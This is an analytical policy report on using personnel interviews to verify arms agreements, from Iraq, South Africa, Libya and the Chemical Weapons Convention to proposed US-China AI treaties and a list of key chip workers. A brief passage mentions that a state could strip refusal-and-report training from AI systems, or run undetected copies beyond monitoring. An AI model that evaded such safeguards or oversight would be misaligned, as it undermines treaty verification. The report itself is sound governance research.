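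Kelley (2020), in *A Technical Retrospective of the Former South African Nuclear Weapon Programme*, reports that South Africa gave the IAEA full access to people for interviews and to most records, except on two subjects. Inspectors could not ask who had supplied the programme from abroad, because the answers might have led to prosecutions for breaking sanctions. They also could not ask about the aircraft and missiles meant to carry the bombs, because South Africa had only recently stopped fighting in Angola and did not want to reveal its conventional forces.

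The staff mattered more because de Klerk had issued an order on 17 March to destroy the programme's documents. Officials finished destroying them on 23 March, the day before his speech. According to the IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993), its team reconstructed the programme's history from surviving papers and from "interviews with principal personnel" at the sites.

The most useful result concerned uranium at South Africa's pilot enrichment plant. The amount of uranium-235, the isotope a bomb needs, that enters such a plant should match the amount in its products and waste. The figures did not match, which could have meant someone had hidden bomb material. Inspectors reviewed the plant's running and shutdown periods with officials and re-examined the records, and most of the discrepancy disappeared. Probably neither the records nor the officials would have been enough alone.

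The inspectors also had to accept some statements they couldn't check. South African staff said they had kept no records of the natural and depleted uranium in their experimental devices because they considered it ordinary metal. The same statement from an Iraqi official in 1992 would have sounded like concealment. It was easier to believe from the South Africans because the inspectors' audit had accounted for all the highly enriched uranium supplied for weapons.

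Because the IAEA must not spread knowledge of bomb design to its own staff, the two sides agreed that Kelley, the only team member with an American weapons clearance, would conduct the interviews on that subject. He later gave the director general a summary without design details. He writes that some colleagues from countries without nuclear weapons still tried "aggressively" to get design information. Governments also used inducements such as fine dining to encourage inspectors to pass on what they had learned.

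Kelley thinks the two exclusions did no harm, and notes that South Africans occasionally ignored them in private conversation. But the Wisconsin Project's *South Africa's Nuclear Autopsy* argues that the programme had depended on foreign help from the beginning. The inspectors could establish that the bombs were gone without investigating that help, but they would have had to investigate it to trace the suppliers, who might have had other customers.

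South Africa was much less open about Project Coast, its chemical and biological weapons programme, than about its nuclear programme. Much of what the public knows about Project Coast emerged only in 1998, at hearings of the Truth and Reconciliation Commission. South Africa had ratified the Biological Weapons Convention in 1975, so admitting to biological weapons meant admitting to a breach. Its nuclear programme had broken no treaty, so being frank about it carried less legal risk. That frankness is therefore weak evidence of how a state with something illegal to hide would behave.

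### Libya

Libya did have something illegal to hide. It had imported parts for thousands of centrifuges, and it had not declared some work with nuclear material that its safeguards agreement required it to declare. It began secret negotiations with Washington and London in March 2003, the month of the invasion of Iraq. In October, Britain and others intercepted a large shipment of centrifuge parts on its way to Libya, and in December Libya renounced its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes.

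Kelley calls Libya's renunciation voluntary but also says the country feared it might be next after Iraq. Libya wanted to end sanctions and return to the oil market too. Historians disagree about how much each motive mattered, and the case can't settle the question because all of the motives favored renunciation. Libya's choice was not free in the sense that South Africa's was.

In the IAEA's small weapons inspection, Kelley and a French colleague spent about 30 person-days in the field and visited about 20 sites, which they chose jointly with the Libyan organisation that had run the programme. They agreed terms verbally with their Libyan hosts, who usually answered access requests within a day. Libya also handed over nuclear bomb drawings from Pakistan that Western intelligence had not known about.

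Libyan officials said that they had never looked at the drawings or made plans from them. The inspectors couldn't verify that nobody had looked at the drawings, but they could test the claim about plans by working out what equipment a builder would need and looking for it. They found furnaces in missile factories that could have been adapted to melt uranium, but nobody was using them for that. The inspectors judged Libya's denial of any weapon-building to be largely true.

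Meetings with missile staff revealed that the senior managers of the missile and nuclear programmes knew each other and were on bad terms, which the declaration had left out. The missile staff thought the nuclear programme an unnecessary rival for money, and some nuclear officials left the meetings, apparently because they were unwelcome. This is mild evidence against a joint effort to put a bomb on a missile. The inspectors learned about the bad relations by watching people together, which they couldn't have done in one-to-one interviews.

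Libya refused to provide financial records and government orders, apparently to avoid exposing corrupt officials. The inspectors travelled with government drivers and had no briefing from other governments, so they were unlikely to find a site that their hosts did not mention. Kelley says cooperation "stopped quickly" once the United States and Britain declared themselves satisfied and sanctions ended. In 2011, after rebels overthrew Muammar Gaddafi with the help of NATO air strikes, the new government declared chemical munitions that he had concealed.

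Gaddafi's fate is likely to discourage other rulers from giving up their weapons programmes. He gave up his partly to avoid an invasion, and eight years later a Western air campaign helped to remove him. A ruler considering the same bargain now would want a stronger guarantee than Gaddafi got, particularly if inspectors also asked for the names of the people who could restart a programme.

### The Chemical Weapons Convention

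Nearly every country has accepted one kind of interview right without being defeated or threatened. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has 193 members, all bound by its interview clause (paragraph 46 in Part II of the Verification Annex, published by the OPCW).

Inspectors have the right to interview "any facility personnel", but only to establish relevant facts and only with representatives of the inspected State Party present. They may ask only for information that the inspection needs. The state may object to questions it considers "not relevant to the inspection". If the head of the inspection team insists that a question is relevant, the inspectors must submit it to the state in writing for reply.

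A disputed question therefore goes to the government instead of the employee, who may be the only person who knows the answer. Inspectors respond to a refusal by recording it, with the explanation given, in the part of their report on cooperation. If the matter remains unresolved, the OPCW's director-general asks the state for clarification and can then take the matter to the Executive Council.

Other rules in the annex also favour the host, whose officials may observe everything the inspectors do. In FAS's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, a copy of the same rules, the host supplies interpreters for interviews and may reject an individual inspector. Iraq, by contrast, had to accept UNSCOM's inspectors unconditionally. The interview clause does not mention a lawyer or a right to stay silent, so it leaves both to national law.

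A separate provision lets inspectors investigating an alleged chemical attack interview victims, eyewitnesses and medical staff, according to Acts Online's *Investigations in Cases of Alleged Use of Chemical Weapons*. This is a much wider group than the staff of one site. But the host's right to observe applies to all inspections unless a more specific rule replaces it, and the provision on witnesses does not obviously do so. The Convention's members agreed to let inspectors question more people in these investigations, but apparently not in private.

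### Missile treaties and the biological protocol

The missile treaties between Washington and Moscow gave inspectors even less access to people. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles and the later START agreements required each side to list its missiles, launchers and bases, but not its missile designers, and gave inspectors no general right to question them. The two governments exchanged only the names of their own inspectors, so that each could object to people it distrusted. Escorts from the host government accompanied the inspectors and handled their questions.

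Under the 1987 treaty, American inspectors kept watch outside a missile plant at Votkinsk in Russia for 13 years, while Soviet and then Russian inspectors did the same at Magna, Utah. They checked vehicles leaving the gates for banned missiles. Hundreds of people who knew what the plant made must have passed them every day, but the treaty gave the inspectors no right to question them.

This is weaker evidence against interviews than it looks. Missiles are large, and satellites can photograph many of the places where armies keep them. The two governments could verify most of each other's promises by counting and measuring, so they had little reason to argue over access to engineers. They would have more reason to do so if they were limiting something easier to hide.

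Biological weapons are much easier to hide, and negotiators did consider using interviews to verify the ban on them. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectorate. In 1992 and 1993 government experts included interviewing among 21 possible ways to verify it, and negotiators later put interviews into a draft protocol as one method for investigating suspected breaches. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001, saying it would endanger national security and commercial secrets without catching cheats.

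Opponents in the United States also believed that an enforcement protocol would violate the Constitution's rules on appointing officials, searches and due process, according to a paper published by the Federalist Society, an American association of conservative and libertarian lawyers. All these objections were to inspection in general, so the protocol's failure does not show that interviews in particular were unacceptable.

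Since 1991, members of the Biological Weapons Convention have asked each other for annual reports on their biological defence laboratories, including the number of scientists, engineers and technicians at each, but not their names. Governments are politically expected to submit these reports but face no penalty if they don't, and many don't. Headcounts may be about as much as governments will disclose about their specialists without pressure.

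### Secrets unrelated to the treaty

Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman offer the most general explanation in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020). They argue that monitoring must reveal enough to assure a state's rival that the state is complying, but not so much that the state becomes easier to attack. If no level of monitoring meets both conditions, no deal is possible. They find this trade-off in Iraq after the Gulf War, in the arms competition between the world wars and in the Cold War.

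Interviews make the trade-off harder because the host can cover the sensitive parts of a missile during an inspection and leave the rest visible, but it can't cover part of a person's memory. A missile designer may know both whether the state is cheating and how to defeat its missiles, and a careless answer can reveal both. The official who sits in on a Chemical Weapons Convention interview can use his right to object to protect secrets, but he can use it just as well to hide cheating.

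Nuclear powers have been wary of much smaller risks than those posed by interviews. From 1996 to 2002 the United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on a way for international inspectors to check material from dismantled weapons. They tested "information barriers", machines that would measure an object and report a conclusion without showing the inspector secret data, a safeguard that doesn't exist for interviews. Kelley says the governments still judged the possible leaks too risky, and nobody put the system into use.

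South Africa is the best counterexample, since inspectors did their job there even though two subjects, suppliers and delivery systems, were closed to them. But both subjects could be separated from the question of whether the bombs still existed. If a state is suspected of continuing a programme, they might be the best evidence.

### Sovereignty and individual rights

Governments often object that questioning their citizens is a matter for the state alone. This helps explain why they insist on having an official in the room, but by itself it explains little of their resistance, because the same governments let foreign inspectors into chemical plants at short notice. The objection also makes inspectorates reluctant to use powers they have on paper. The IAEA has tried special inspections only twice, in North Korea and, at Romania's own request, in Romania. Kelley thinks it has in practice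 forfeited the right through disuse.

Individual rights are a more serious obstacle, at least to compulsory interviews. For *A Comparative Study of the Legal Implementation of the Chemical Weapons Convention* (1993), prepared for the US Defense Nuclear Agency, Tanzman, Gualtieri and colleagues asked legal scholars about 18 countries, including Russia, China, Iran, Germany and Japan. All agreed that an international inspection would count as an act of the host state. Constitutional limits on what a government may do to its citizens would therefore also apply to the inspection.

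Most of the 18 countries had a right against self-incrimination, but they were divided on whether a government could compel self-incriminating testimony by granting immunity from prosecution. In most of them, prosecutors could use evidence from an administrative inspection in a later criminal case. An employee who admitted to an inspector that he had mixed a banned chemical might therefore have supplied the evidence to convict him, so a competent lawyer would have advised him not to answer.

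Even so, Tanzman and colleagues found no constitutional barrier that would prevent the Convention from working, and most countries have since joined it. American law requires the government to seek the consent of a site's owner or operator, as Justia's *Warrants* sets out, and lets it apply for a warrant if they refuse. A warrant can give inspectors access to the site, but it can't compel an engineer to answer their questions.

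Citizens' rights are therefore a good reason for a government to reject compulsory interviews, but not voluntary ones. A government that cites those rights to insist on having an official in the room is usually protecting itself, since a witness who wants protection could bring a lawyer of his own choosing.

Legal rights also bind some governments more than others. An American company's engineer can decline an interview without serious consequences. An authoritarian government may give its engineers the same right on paper and still order them to attend and give prepared answers. Under identical treaty terms, inspectors might therefore get more refusals in an open society than in an authoritarian state, where they might hear more rehearsed denials.

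### Recruitment and reciprocity

An interview also gives a foreigner time with someone who knows secrets and may be unhappy, underpaid or afraid. An intelligence service would value the same meeting, especially if it took place abroad and the witness's family had already left the country. Governments can't easily rule out an intelligence service's involvement, because an international inspectorate depends on staff from many countries. Kelley notes that the IAEA does not formally vet its employees. Even in South Africa, where the host government cooperated, the inspectors' own governments tried to find out what they had learned.

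Spies can already approach many civilian scientists at conferences and trade fairs without the help of a treaty. They have fewer such chances with people in secret programmes, whose governments may keep them from travelling, and these are the people inspectors most want to see. Letting the host reject particular inspectors reduces the danger that spies will use interviews to reach them, though a cheating state would probably reject the best questioners first.

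Reciprocity limits what governments ask for. The United States did not have to offer its own weapons scientists for interview in return for the interviews in Iraq. When a rule applies to both sides, each government has to consider that its own specialists would be questioned too. In 1984 the United States proposed inspections "anywhere, anytime" for a chemical weapons treaty, and many diplomats assumed that Moscow would refuse. The Soviet Union accepted the principle in 1987. The United States then had second thoughts about opening its own secret sites, and by 1991 it was proposing weaker terms.

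The Convention that followed applied equally to all parties and included a weak interview clause. States can therefore agree to interviews under reciprocal rules, but reciprocity tends to limit the right to what the most secretive important party would tolerate at home. The United States' own implementing law also lets the president refuse an inspection that may threaten national security.

### Which forms of access require coercion

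The record is small, and two or three new cases could change it. So far, coercion has not been necessary for interviews as such, but only for the versions that put a witness beyond his government's supervision:

| Form of access | Accepted without a Security Council demand | Demanded by the Security Council |
|---|---|---|
| Interview at a site with an official present | Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention | Not needed as a separate demand |
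| Interviews across a whole programme | South Africa; Libya, under heavy pressure | Iraq, Iran and Syria |
| Private interview as a right | None | Iraq |
| Interview abroad | None | Iraq, where it was never used |
| Names of all past and present staff | None | Iraq |

Inspectors could not compel a witness to answer even in Iraq. Only occupying armies have come close, by holding witnesses prisoner in Germany in 1945 and in Iraq after 2003.

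South Africa's case suggests that a state can grant broader access without being threatened. Its specialists could talk about nearly everything because the programme was over and the government wanted the world to believe it. A compute treaty could not count on the same conditions, since its parties would still be making chips and competing to make better ones. The United States and China also can't impose terms on each other as the Security Council did on Iraq. If they agreed to interviews at all, they would probably start with something like the Chemical Weapons Convention's clause. Inspectors would then have to negotiate for private interviews, and each government would also have to allow its own engineers to take part.

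## What proposed AI agreements say about interviewing people

Researchers have published several proposals for verifying an AI agreement between the United States and China. Most include interviews but give few details about the terms. The most complete treaty text is the November 2025 draft by Scher and colleagues, which would limit chips and training runs and also restrict some AI research.

### Interviews by the rival government

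Article IX of the draft lets an international technical body choose how to check compliance with the research restrictions. It suggests that American and Chinese officials interview researchers who once worked on restricted topics or now work in neighbouring fields. The body could also monitor where those researchers work, and the two governments could place auditors inside selected organisations, such as former AI laboratories.

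These are only suggestions, so a government that signed would promise to help with whatever methods the body adopted without knowing whether they would include interviews. Article IX also does not specify where an interview would take place, who could record it or whether a researcher could refuse.

Monitoring employment is the proposed measure closest to a personnel declaration. As a precedent, Scher and colleagues cite the International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994 to keep former Soviet nuclear researchers in peaceful jobs. A scientist who depends on such a centre for his salary has a reason to tell it where he works that he would not have if his government had merely listed him. They estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, which looks manageable because it is not many more than the 3,500 people UNSCOM knew of in Iraq's programmes.

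The choice of interviewers is riskier. UNSCOM's inspectors worked for the UN, even if governments had lent them, whereas these interviewers would openly work for the rival government. Each side would trust its own people's reports, but a Chinese researcher who spoke frankly to an American official would look very much like a spy. Baker and colleagues mention a compromise in which a national verification office hires citizens of third countries to conduct the interviews.

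The draft is also unclear about who would see the answers. Article IX would protect individuals' privacy in reports to the agreement's Executive Council. But Article X requires the technical body to give the United States and China all the compliance information it receives, and not to "filter or withhold" any. Read literally, Article X would require the body to give a Chinese engineer's answers to Beijing once it received them.

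Inspectors might also be unable to act on a useful answer. In Iraq and Syria, testimony helped most when it gave inspectors a place to search. Under the draft, searching a suspected site requires the consensus of the Executive Council, whose first members would be the United States and China, so either country could block a search on its own territory.

### Asylum for people who report violations

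Article X gives whistleblowers much more protection than Article IX gives interviewees. It covers employees, contractors, suppliers and public officials, along with relatives and close associates whom a disclosure puts at risk. Governments may not dismiss, threaten, prosecute or imprison them, and confidentiality agreements do not bind them. The parties must offer whistleblowers and their families asylum or humanitarian protection, issue travel documents and coordinate safe transit.

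This goes well beyond resolution 1441, which let inspectors help Iraqi witnesses travel but did not say where they could settle. Scher and colleagues cite two American laws as precedents for preparing places in advance. A 1949 law let in up to a hundred defectors a year with their immediate families, and a 1992 law offered up to 750 visas to scientists from the former Soviet Union. But the United States passed those laws without asking Moscow to help people leave, whereas the draft asks each government to cooperate in the departure of its own citizens. The drafters accept that paying whistleblowers might look like paying people to betray their countries, and asylum could give the same impression.

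The protection depends on giving "credible information" about a violation in good faith. An interviewee who told inspectors about hidden chips would presumably qualify, but one who truthfully said he had seen nothing would not, even though his government might suspect he had said more.

### How interviews compare with other methods

In June 2026 Scher catalogued 28 ways to verify restrictions on AI research and ranked them informally by cost and benefit. Among the eight that target covert projects, interviews rank fourth, after whistleblowing, intelligence gathering on known suspects, and intelligence gathering to find unknown ones. That order makes sense for a secret project, because a whistleblower or a spy can reveal something nobody suspected, while an interviewer must first identify someone to interview.

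Scher would interview officials as well as researchers, and thinks interviews would be easy to introduce. The catalogue also proposes that five or more employees from different divisions regularly sign statements that their organisation is doing no restricted research. Scher expects that a highly competent cheat could easily get around this. Still, a signed statement would give an interviewer something specific to ask about, such as how the signatory knew it was true.

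Scher and Thiergart recommend neutral locations for interviews and guarantees of safety. They rate interviews as highly feasible within a year, but they assume that governments already want an agreement badly, so the rating mainly shows that interviews need no new technology. Even with a unanimous Security Council resolution behind it, UNMOVIC was still working out how to interview Iraqis abroad after three months. A neutral location is also much easier to provide than a guarantee of safety, which has to hold after the witness goes home.

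### Why large groups may struggle to lie

Baker and colleagues make interviews one of six layers of verification. The three technical layers are security features inside AI chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power use. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence. Each layer is meant to be able to detect cheating even if the others fail.

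How useful interviews are depends on the size of the workforce. The published credits for OpenAI's GPT-4 list 287 contributors, and those for Google's Gemini list 1,254. Many others would know something about a violation. Baker and colleagues note that an undeclared data centre would involve builders, maintenance workers, guards, suppliers, and finance and legal staff. A state that tampered with the monitoring hardware would probably need specialists in hardware security. One academic estimated that the United States had 100 to 200 such specialists, few enough for inspectors to get to know.

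To support a false story, all these people must agree on far more than a denial. For example, an engineer's account of what he did last spring has to match his manager's account and be consistent with the electricity bill.

Baker and colleagues would protect secrets by limiting interviewers to questions that both sides had agreed on. They also describe how an employee could check his employer's declaration about his own work. He would read it on a computer while representatives of both sides watched him from where they could not see the screen. He could then tell the inspectors that the declaration was wrong without showing them any code.

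Fixed questions let the state rehearse the answers. UNSCOM's question about 17 missing tons of growth media is unlikely to have appeared on a list agreed in advance. A workable list would probably have to define subjects, such as purchases or staff transfers, and leave the wording to the interviewer.

The state might also send impostors. Inspectors could compare a person's claimed job with his publications and social media, test whether he knows the work, and check whether his team is a normal size. UNSCOM similarly noticed that Iraq's list of biological staff had hardly any middle managers.

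Baker and colleagues think much better lie detectors could make interviews more reliable, but they decline to recommend developing them because governments could abuse the technology. Scher instead suggests funding the research, arguing that even a weak signal could prompt further investigation. Baker and colleagues seem to have the better case, because a government with a reliable lie detector could use it to question every employee who returned from an interview about what they had told the inspectors.

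### The Oxford objection

*Verification for International AI Governance*, a July 2025 report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, led from Oxford University, is much more sceptical. The field is small, and papers that disagree share contributors. Aaron Scher is one of the report's many authors, as is Miles Brundage, who also worked on the six-layer proposal. The report notes that its authors do not all agree with every claim.

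Sceptics argue that a state can show inspectors what a known team does but cannot easily show that no other team exists. A treaty could oblige employees to tell the truth, but the state would still decide whom to employ and whom inspectors could interview. It could keep anyone who had seen a violation away from the inspectors, staff the project with loyal people, or threaten employees' families. Inspectors might never learn about the threats, even if they saw all of a company's personnel rules.

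Harack and colleagues test this against an unusually generous whistleblower scheme. Everyone in a position to know about a violation would regularly travel to a secure neutral building. Each person might pass on as little as a single yes or no, and both governments would see only the combined result. The state could still cheat by moving the violation outside the group, or by convincing the group's members that it would punish all of them if anyone reported something.

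They also expect governments to refuse effective interviews when their security is at stake, because questioning thorough enough to catch a determined cheat would expose other secrets. They think interviews could work very well in low-stakes settings, where nobody would go to extraordinary lengths to deceive the inspectors. They would use whistleblower schemes for academic research in open societies, but not for armies or secret government projects. They would put most of the effort into monitoring hardware.

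### Loyalty, numbers and accidental disclosures

The two reports agree more than their conclusions suggest. Baker and colleagues call the effectiveness of interviews "unclear" and accept that a small, carefully vetted group might defeat them. The main difference is that Harack and colleagues think an interview's usefulness depends on whether the witness knows something and wants to reveal it, while Baker and colleagues also count on witnesses who reveal things by mistake.

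There is some historical evidence for each side. In Iraq, inspectors got useful information without needing a disloyal witness. An official accidentally told them about anthrax dumped in the desert, and his colleagues told a false story about burned-down clinics that UNSCOM could disprove. But in Syria, more than 70 interviews over a decade left large gaps, and former staff described undeclared sites only after the government had fallen.

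A simple calculation shows how much depends on the number of witnesses and their loyalty. Suppose every participant whom inspectors interview has a small, independent chance of giving the violation away. With n participants and a chance p for each, inspectors learn of it with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. The values of n and p here are invented:

| Participants interviewed | Chance that each gives it away | Chance that inspectors learn of it |
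|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 95% |
| 300 | 0.1% | 26% |
| 30 | 1% | 26% |
| 30 | 0.1% | 3% |

A cheating state gains about as much from keeping 90% of the participants away from inspectors as from making all of them ten times less likely to talk. If it does both, interviews are nearly useless. This estimate also assumes that each participant decides independently whether to talk, which makes interviews look more effective than they are, since a government can coach everyone at once.

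The Oxford objection applies most strongly to a secret project that a state has staffed from scratch. It is weaker at declared workplaces, where most people got their jobs for ordinary reasons and may notice if the state removes colleagues who know about the violation. It is also weaker for a secret fab than for a secret AI research team. A few dozen trusted researchers might make progress with chips the state already has, but a fab needs many more people, and it is harder to choose all of them for loyalty.

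### An official from home in the room

Two proposals, one by Scher and colleagues and one by Scher alone, would allow a researcher's home country to oversee interviews to prevent misconduct. Misconduct is a reasonable worry when the interviewer works for a rival power. But a cheating government would oversee every interview, and many honest governments would too, so inspectors could infer little from an official's presence.

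The official's presence would discourage deliberate disclosures most. Few people would report their government's violation in front of its representative, and the asylum offered in Article X is of little use to someone who cannot ask for it privately. Inspectors might still notice slips and contradictions, though UNSCOM's experience with minders suggests that the official would interrupt some of those too.

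Baker and colleagues offer a better safeguard. If both sides agree on the permitted questions, the government can ask its employees afterwards whether the interviewer asked any others. It can also ask what they answered, so employees would still have something to fear. But they could leave things out when they report back, which they could not do if a government official had heard the whole conversation.

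They also suggest sending relevant employees on regular visits to a building that the inspectors control. If every visit lasts the same time, a long conversation does not identify anyone as an informant. Most of this benefit would be lost if a treaty let an official into the room.

### When AI systems do the work

Automation could leave inspectors with fewer people to interview. Scher writes that most AI research now needs both human experts and computing power, but will need only computing power once AI systems can do the research themselves. An AI system is easy to copy and harder to detect than a human researcher.

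The leading AI companies are already trying to automate the work of their engineers and researchers, though people remain important to that work. Scher expects AI to do substantially more of it within several years, so AI systems might be doing much or even all of the research by the time an agreement took effect. A state could then start a secret project with far fewer people. In the calculation above, cutting the number of participants from 300 to 30 reduces the chance of discovery from 95 to 26 per cent, even if the participants are no more loyal.

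Baker and colleagues expect some people to remain even if AI takes over the engineering, including managers, the staff who build and maintain data centres, and those who oversee AI systems in use. Some would make better witnesses than others. The managers would know the project's purpose, but the state would have chosen them carefully. The state could more easily overlook a maintenance worker, who might know how many chips were running but not what the chips were doing.

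AI systems might replace some of the lost witnesses. Baker and colleagues suggest that a treaty could require developers to train AI systems that do engineering work to refuse to help with violations and to report them. A state could remove that training, but the people who removed it would know about the violation. There might be only a few such people, though, and Scher and Thiergart warn that developers cannot yet prevent a determined person from getting a model to break such rules. Scher also notes that close monitoring of AI systems raises fewer moral and legal objections than monitoring people. That helps with declared systems, but inspectors cannot read the records of a copy they don't know about.

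Most of the draft agreements focus on interviewing AI researchers, whose work AI companies are trying to automate. Interviews with people who handle chips, power and buildings should therefore stay useful for longer.

### Auditors inside AI companies

The auditors in Article IX would give inspectors another way to learn what employees know. Scher also proposes such auditors, who would work full time inside selected organisations that are relatively likely to carry out restricted research.

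Scher and colleagues cite two American precedents for keeping inspectors on site. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed resident inspectors at every nuclear power plant in the country since 1978, and meat producers cannot slaughter animals unless government inspectors are present.

Resident auditors have an advantage over visiting interviewers. UNSCOM's teams often stayed for about two weeks, and an Iraqi who spoke to them drew attention to himself. An auditor who comes to the same office every day can learn who works with whom and notice when someone disappears from a project. Employees can also talk to the auditor without making an appointment.

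The two precedents show that private companies can operate with inspectors permanently on site, but not that a company would willingly admit an auditor from a rival power. The inspectors in both cases work for the companies' own government, and the meat producers, at least, have no choice about admitting them. The auditors in Article IX would come from the American and Chinese governments. An American company used to its own country's inspectors might still refuse a Chinese official, and its government would probably support the refusal.

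Scher also describes a milder arrangement, in which organisations keep records such as meeting notes and code changes and hand over selected ones on request. Companies would probably accept this more readily, but it would give weaker evidence, and inspectors would miss anything employees knew but had not written down.

### What the drafts leave out about chip workers

The proposals cover people who make chips in much less detail. Scher and Thiergart include chip production among the claims that interviews and whistleblowers could help verify. Baker and colleagues note that someone might swap a compromised design into a chipmaking machine, and that other staff might then report it. They would limit regular visits at very large suppliers to the most relevant employees, since a company such as TSMC has around 100,000. Scher would monitor chip production through the manufacturers and the companies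 that sell chip-design software, mainly to check that new AI chips do not become more powerful.

The treaty text by Scher and colleagues may cover more chip workers than its drafters intended. Article VIII counts advances in AI chip manufacturing and design as restricted research, so Article IX would let inspectors interview an engineer who had worked on a new manufacturing process. Yet the drafters' notes describe monitoring chip engineers as an optional and costly extra. The articles could also miss the people a secret fab would need. Such a fab could copy an existing process, and the people who know how to run it may never have done any restricted research.

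Article VI, which covers chip plants, would require tracking chips through production, sale and installation, but it sets no terms for questioning the plants' staff. It would halt AI chip production at any plant that inspectors could not monitor, and end monitoring of a plant once it had closed under proper supervision. Both rules make sense for buildings and machines, but they could put experienced engineers out of work, and the article gives inspectors no way to find out where those engineers go next.

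## Which chip workers a treaty should require states to declare

No treaty lists key chip workers, and the published proposals offer little to build on, so this section designs a list. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals and found that only two would monitor where researchers work. In one of the two, Scher and Thiergart briefly discuss tracking "relevant personnel". They estimate that hundreds to thousands of experts have the skills to contribute to frontier AI, chip design or chip fabrication, and that a country would find it very hard to build advanced chip production without them. They do not specify the experts' jobs.

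### Choosing a few thousand people from 900,000

Scher and colleagues counted 896,000 employees at ten leading chip and equipment companies. The total includes everyone at Samsung (263,000) and Huawei (208,000), many of whom make phones or network equipment. The other eight companies employ 425,000 people, including 84,000 at TSMC and 44,000 at ASML.

The figures date from different years between 2023 and 2025, and some have changed a lot since. Stock Analysis' *Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company Limited (TSM)* lists Intel at 85,100 employees, down from 125,000, while Micron, Nvidia and AMD have grown. With these newer numbers, the total is still about 877,000.

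Inspectors could not interview that many people, and a declaration naming all of them would make the important ones hard to find. Scher and colleagues think there may be only a few thousand crucial researchers. Counting by plant gives a similar number. Fewer than 20 fabs matter for AI chips, so naming 100 people at each would list at most 2,000, not counting suppliers and former staff. For comparison, Iraq's list of key nuclear staff had 430 names.

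A job should go on the list if it does well on four tests:

- Few people can do it.
- A secret fab would need someone who can.
- The person doing it learns about more than one step of production.
- Inspectors can check the entry against something other than the state's word.

The first two tests identify the people a cheating state would have to recruit, and the third identifies good witnesses. Some jobs do well on only one of these counts but may still be worth listing.

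The list can leave out most chip designers, who are a large group. A secret fab could do without them by copying an existing design, and the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues already restricts research on better designs.

### The jobs and what people in them know

Process integration engineers belong at the top of the list. An advanced chip goes through more than a thousand manufacturing steps over roughly three months, and these engineers decide the order of the steps and make sure each one works with those before and after it. If a new layer damages the one beneath, for example, they work out which step to change. Few people have brought an advanced process into production, and those who have know the whole sequence.

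Yield engineers track the share of chips that work, and metrology engineers measure wafers during production. Both trace faulty chips back to the step that spoiled them. They also know roughly how many wafers a plant starts and how many good chips it gets, so they might notice if a manager diverted part of the output. Hiding the diversion from them would be hard, because missing wafers would distort their figures.

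Lithography engineers tune the machines that print circuit patterns, aligning each layer with the last to within a few nanometres (millionths of a millimetre). A fab has relatively few of these machines, so inspectors can compare the number of engineers declared with the number of machines. A machine may go missing, but whoever obtained it would still need people to run it. *ASML's Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography and the Limits of Reverse Engineering in China* (Gilli, Gilli and colleagues, 2026) reports that in June the US Commerce Department told ASML of its suspicions about the whereabouts of one EUV machine. The equipment makers' service engineers, who install and repair the machines, are a separate group of witnesses.

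Most AI chips combine a processor with stacks of high-bandwidth memory. Packaging engineers mount them on a shared base. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, only three companies make this memory, and TSMC dominates the packaging method, with no current alternative at comparable scale or yield. A secret fab that made only processors would still need the memory and the packaging, so packaging staff might notice processors arriving from a plant they had never heard of. A state could avoid this by using ordinary memory, but its chips would be slower.

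Mask makers produce the plates whose patterns lithography machines copy onto wafers. An advanced chip needs dozens of them. How much a mask maker learns depends on how companies control changes to a design. A person with manufacturing experience told Baker and colleagues that a change to an existing chip's mask normally leaves a paper trail and needs several levels of approval. Software enforces these approvals, and staff test the chips for anomalies.

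That is one person's account of how an honest company works. Security researchers assume that some insiders may be malicious. *SCARF* (2024), a paper on protecting chips from sabotage during manufacture, allows for a single rogue engineer at the factory. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (2026) warns that an insider who alters layout files or masks can weaken a chip's security while barely affecting how it works. Neither assumption shows how often such tampering happens, but both are reasons not to count on many people noticing a small change. Such changes would matter to a treaty that relied on monitoring features built into chips. A secret production run is harder to hide, because it uses wafers, machine time and memory.

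One more product may not attract attention in a large company. TSMC made 12,682 different products for 534 customers in 2025. An operator who sees an unfamiliar product code has little reason to ask about it, so the list of declared workers should favour the people who approve new products over those who process them.

Procurement staff buy machines, spare parts, gases and chemicals. Many people could do this work, but they see orders for the whole plant, and inspectors can check their answers against suppliers' invoices. UNSCOM exposed Iraq's false account of its growth-media imports in much the same way. Declaring two or three senior buyers per site would probably be enough.

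The list should include site managers mainly because they can be held accountable for what they say about the other workers. They also know the most about a plant's purpose, and inspectors can easily identify them, but a state would choose the manager of a secret fab for loyalty and prepare him carefully for questions.

Cleanroom engineers design the filtered rooms in which chips are made, and water engineers supply the extremely pure water that rinses the wafers. They are useful witnesses because they arrive before the chipmaking machines do. However, drug and display factories employ people with similar skills, so listing them all would add many irrelevant names. According to Daily Sabah, the Shenzhen prototype, a single lithography machine, fills nearly an entire factory floor. Because a fab needs hundreds of machines of various kinds, the list should name only the lead engineers on large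 cleanroom projects.

Etch engineers remove material from the wafer, usually with electrically charged gas, and deposition engineers add thin films to it. A secret fab would need both, and the best are scarce. But there are many etch and deposition engineers overall, and most know their own step far better than the rest of the plant, so only the team leaders need full entries.

The scores below are judgments, and the order of the second and third rows could easily be reversed.

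| Priority | Job | Scarce | Needed by a secret fab | Sees beyond one step | Easy to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Process integration | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| 2 | Yield and metrology | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | Lithography | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| 4 | Advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory | Yes | Usually | Partly | Yes |
| 5 | Mask making | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly |
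| 6 | Procurement | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 7 | Site management | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, but well rehearsed |
| 8 | Cleanroom and ultrapure water | No | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| 9 | Etch and deposition | Partly | Yes | No | Partly |

*Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers et al., 2026) recommends concentrating the strongest checks on the most critical chips, since no single technique protects the whole manufacturing process. A personnel declaration could follow the same principle. States would name the people in key posts and give only headcounts, by job and site, for everyone else. If 30 etch engineers left a plant together, inspectors would see the number drop and could ask why.

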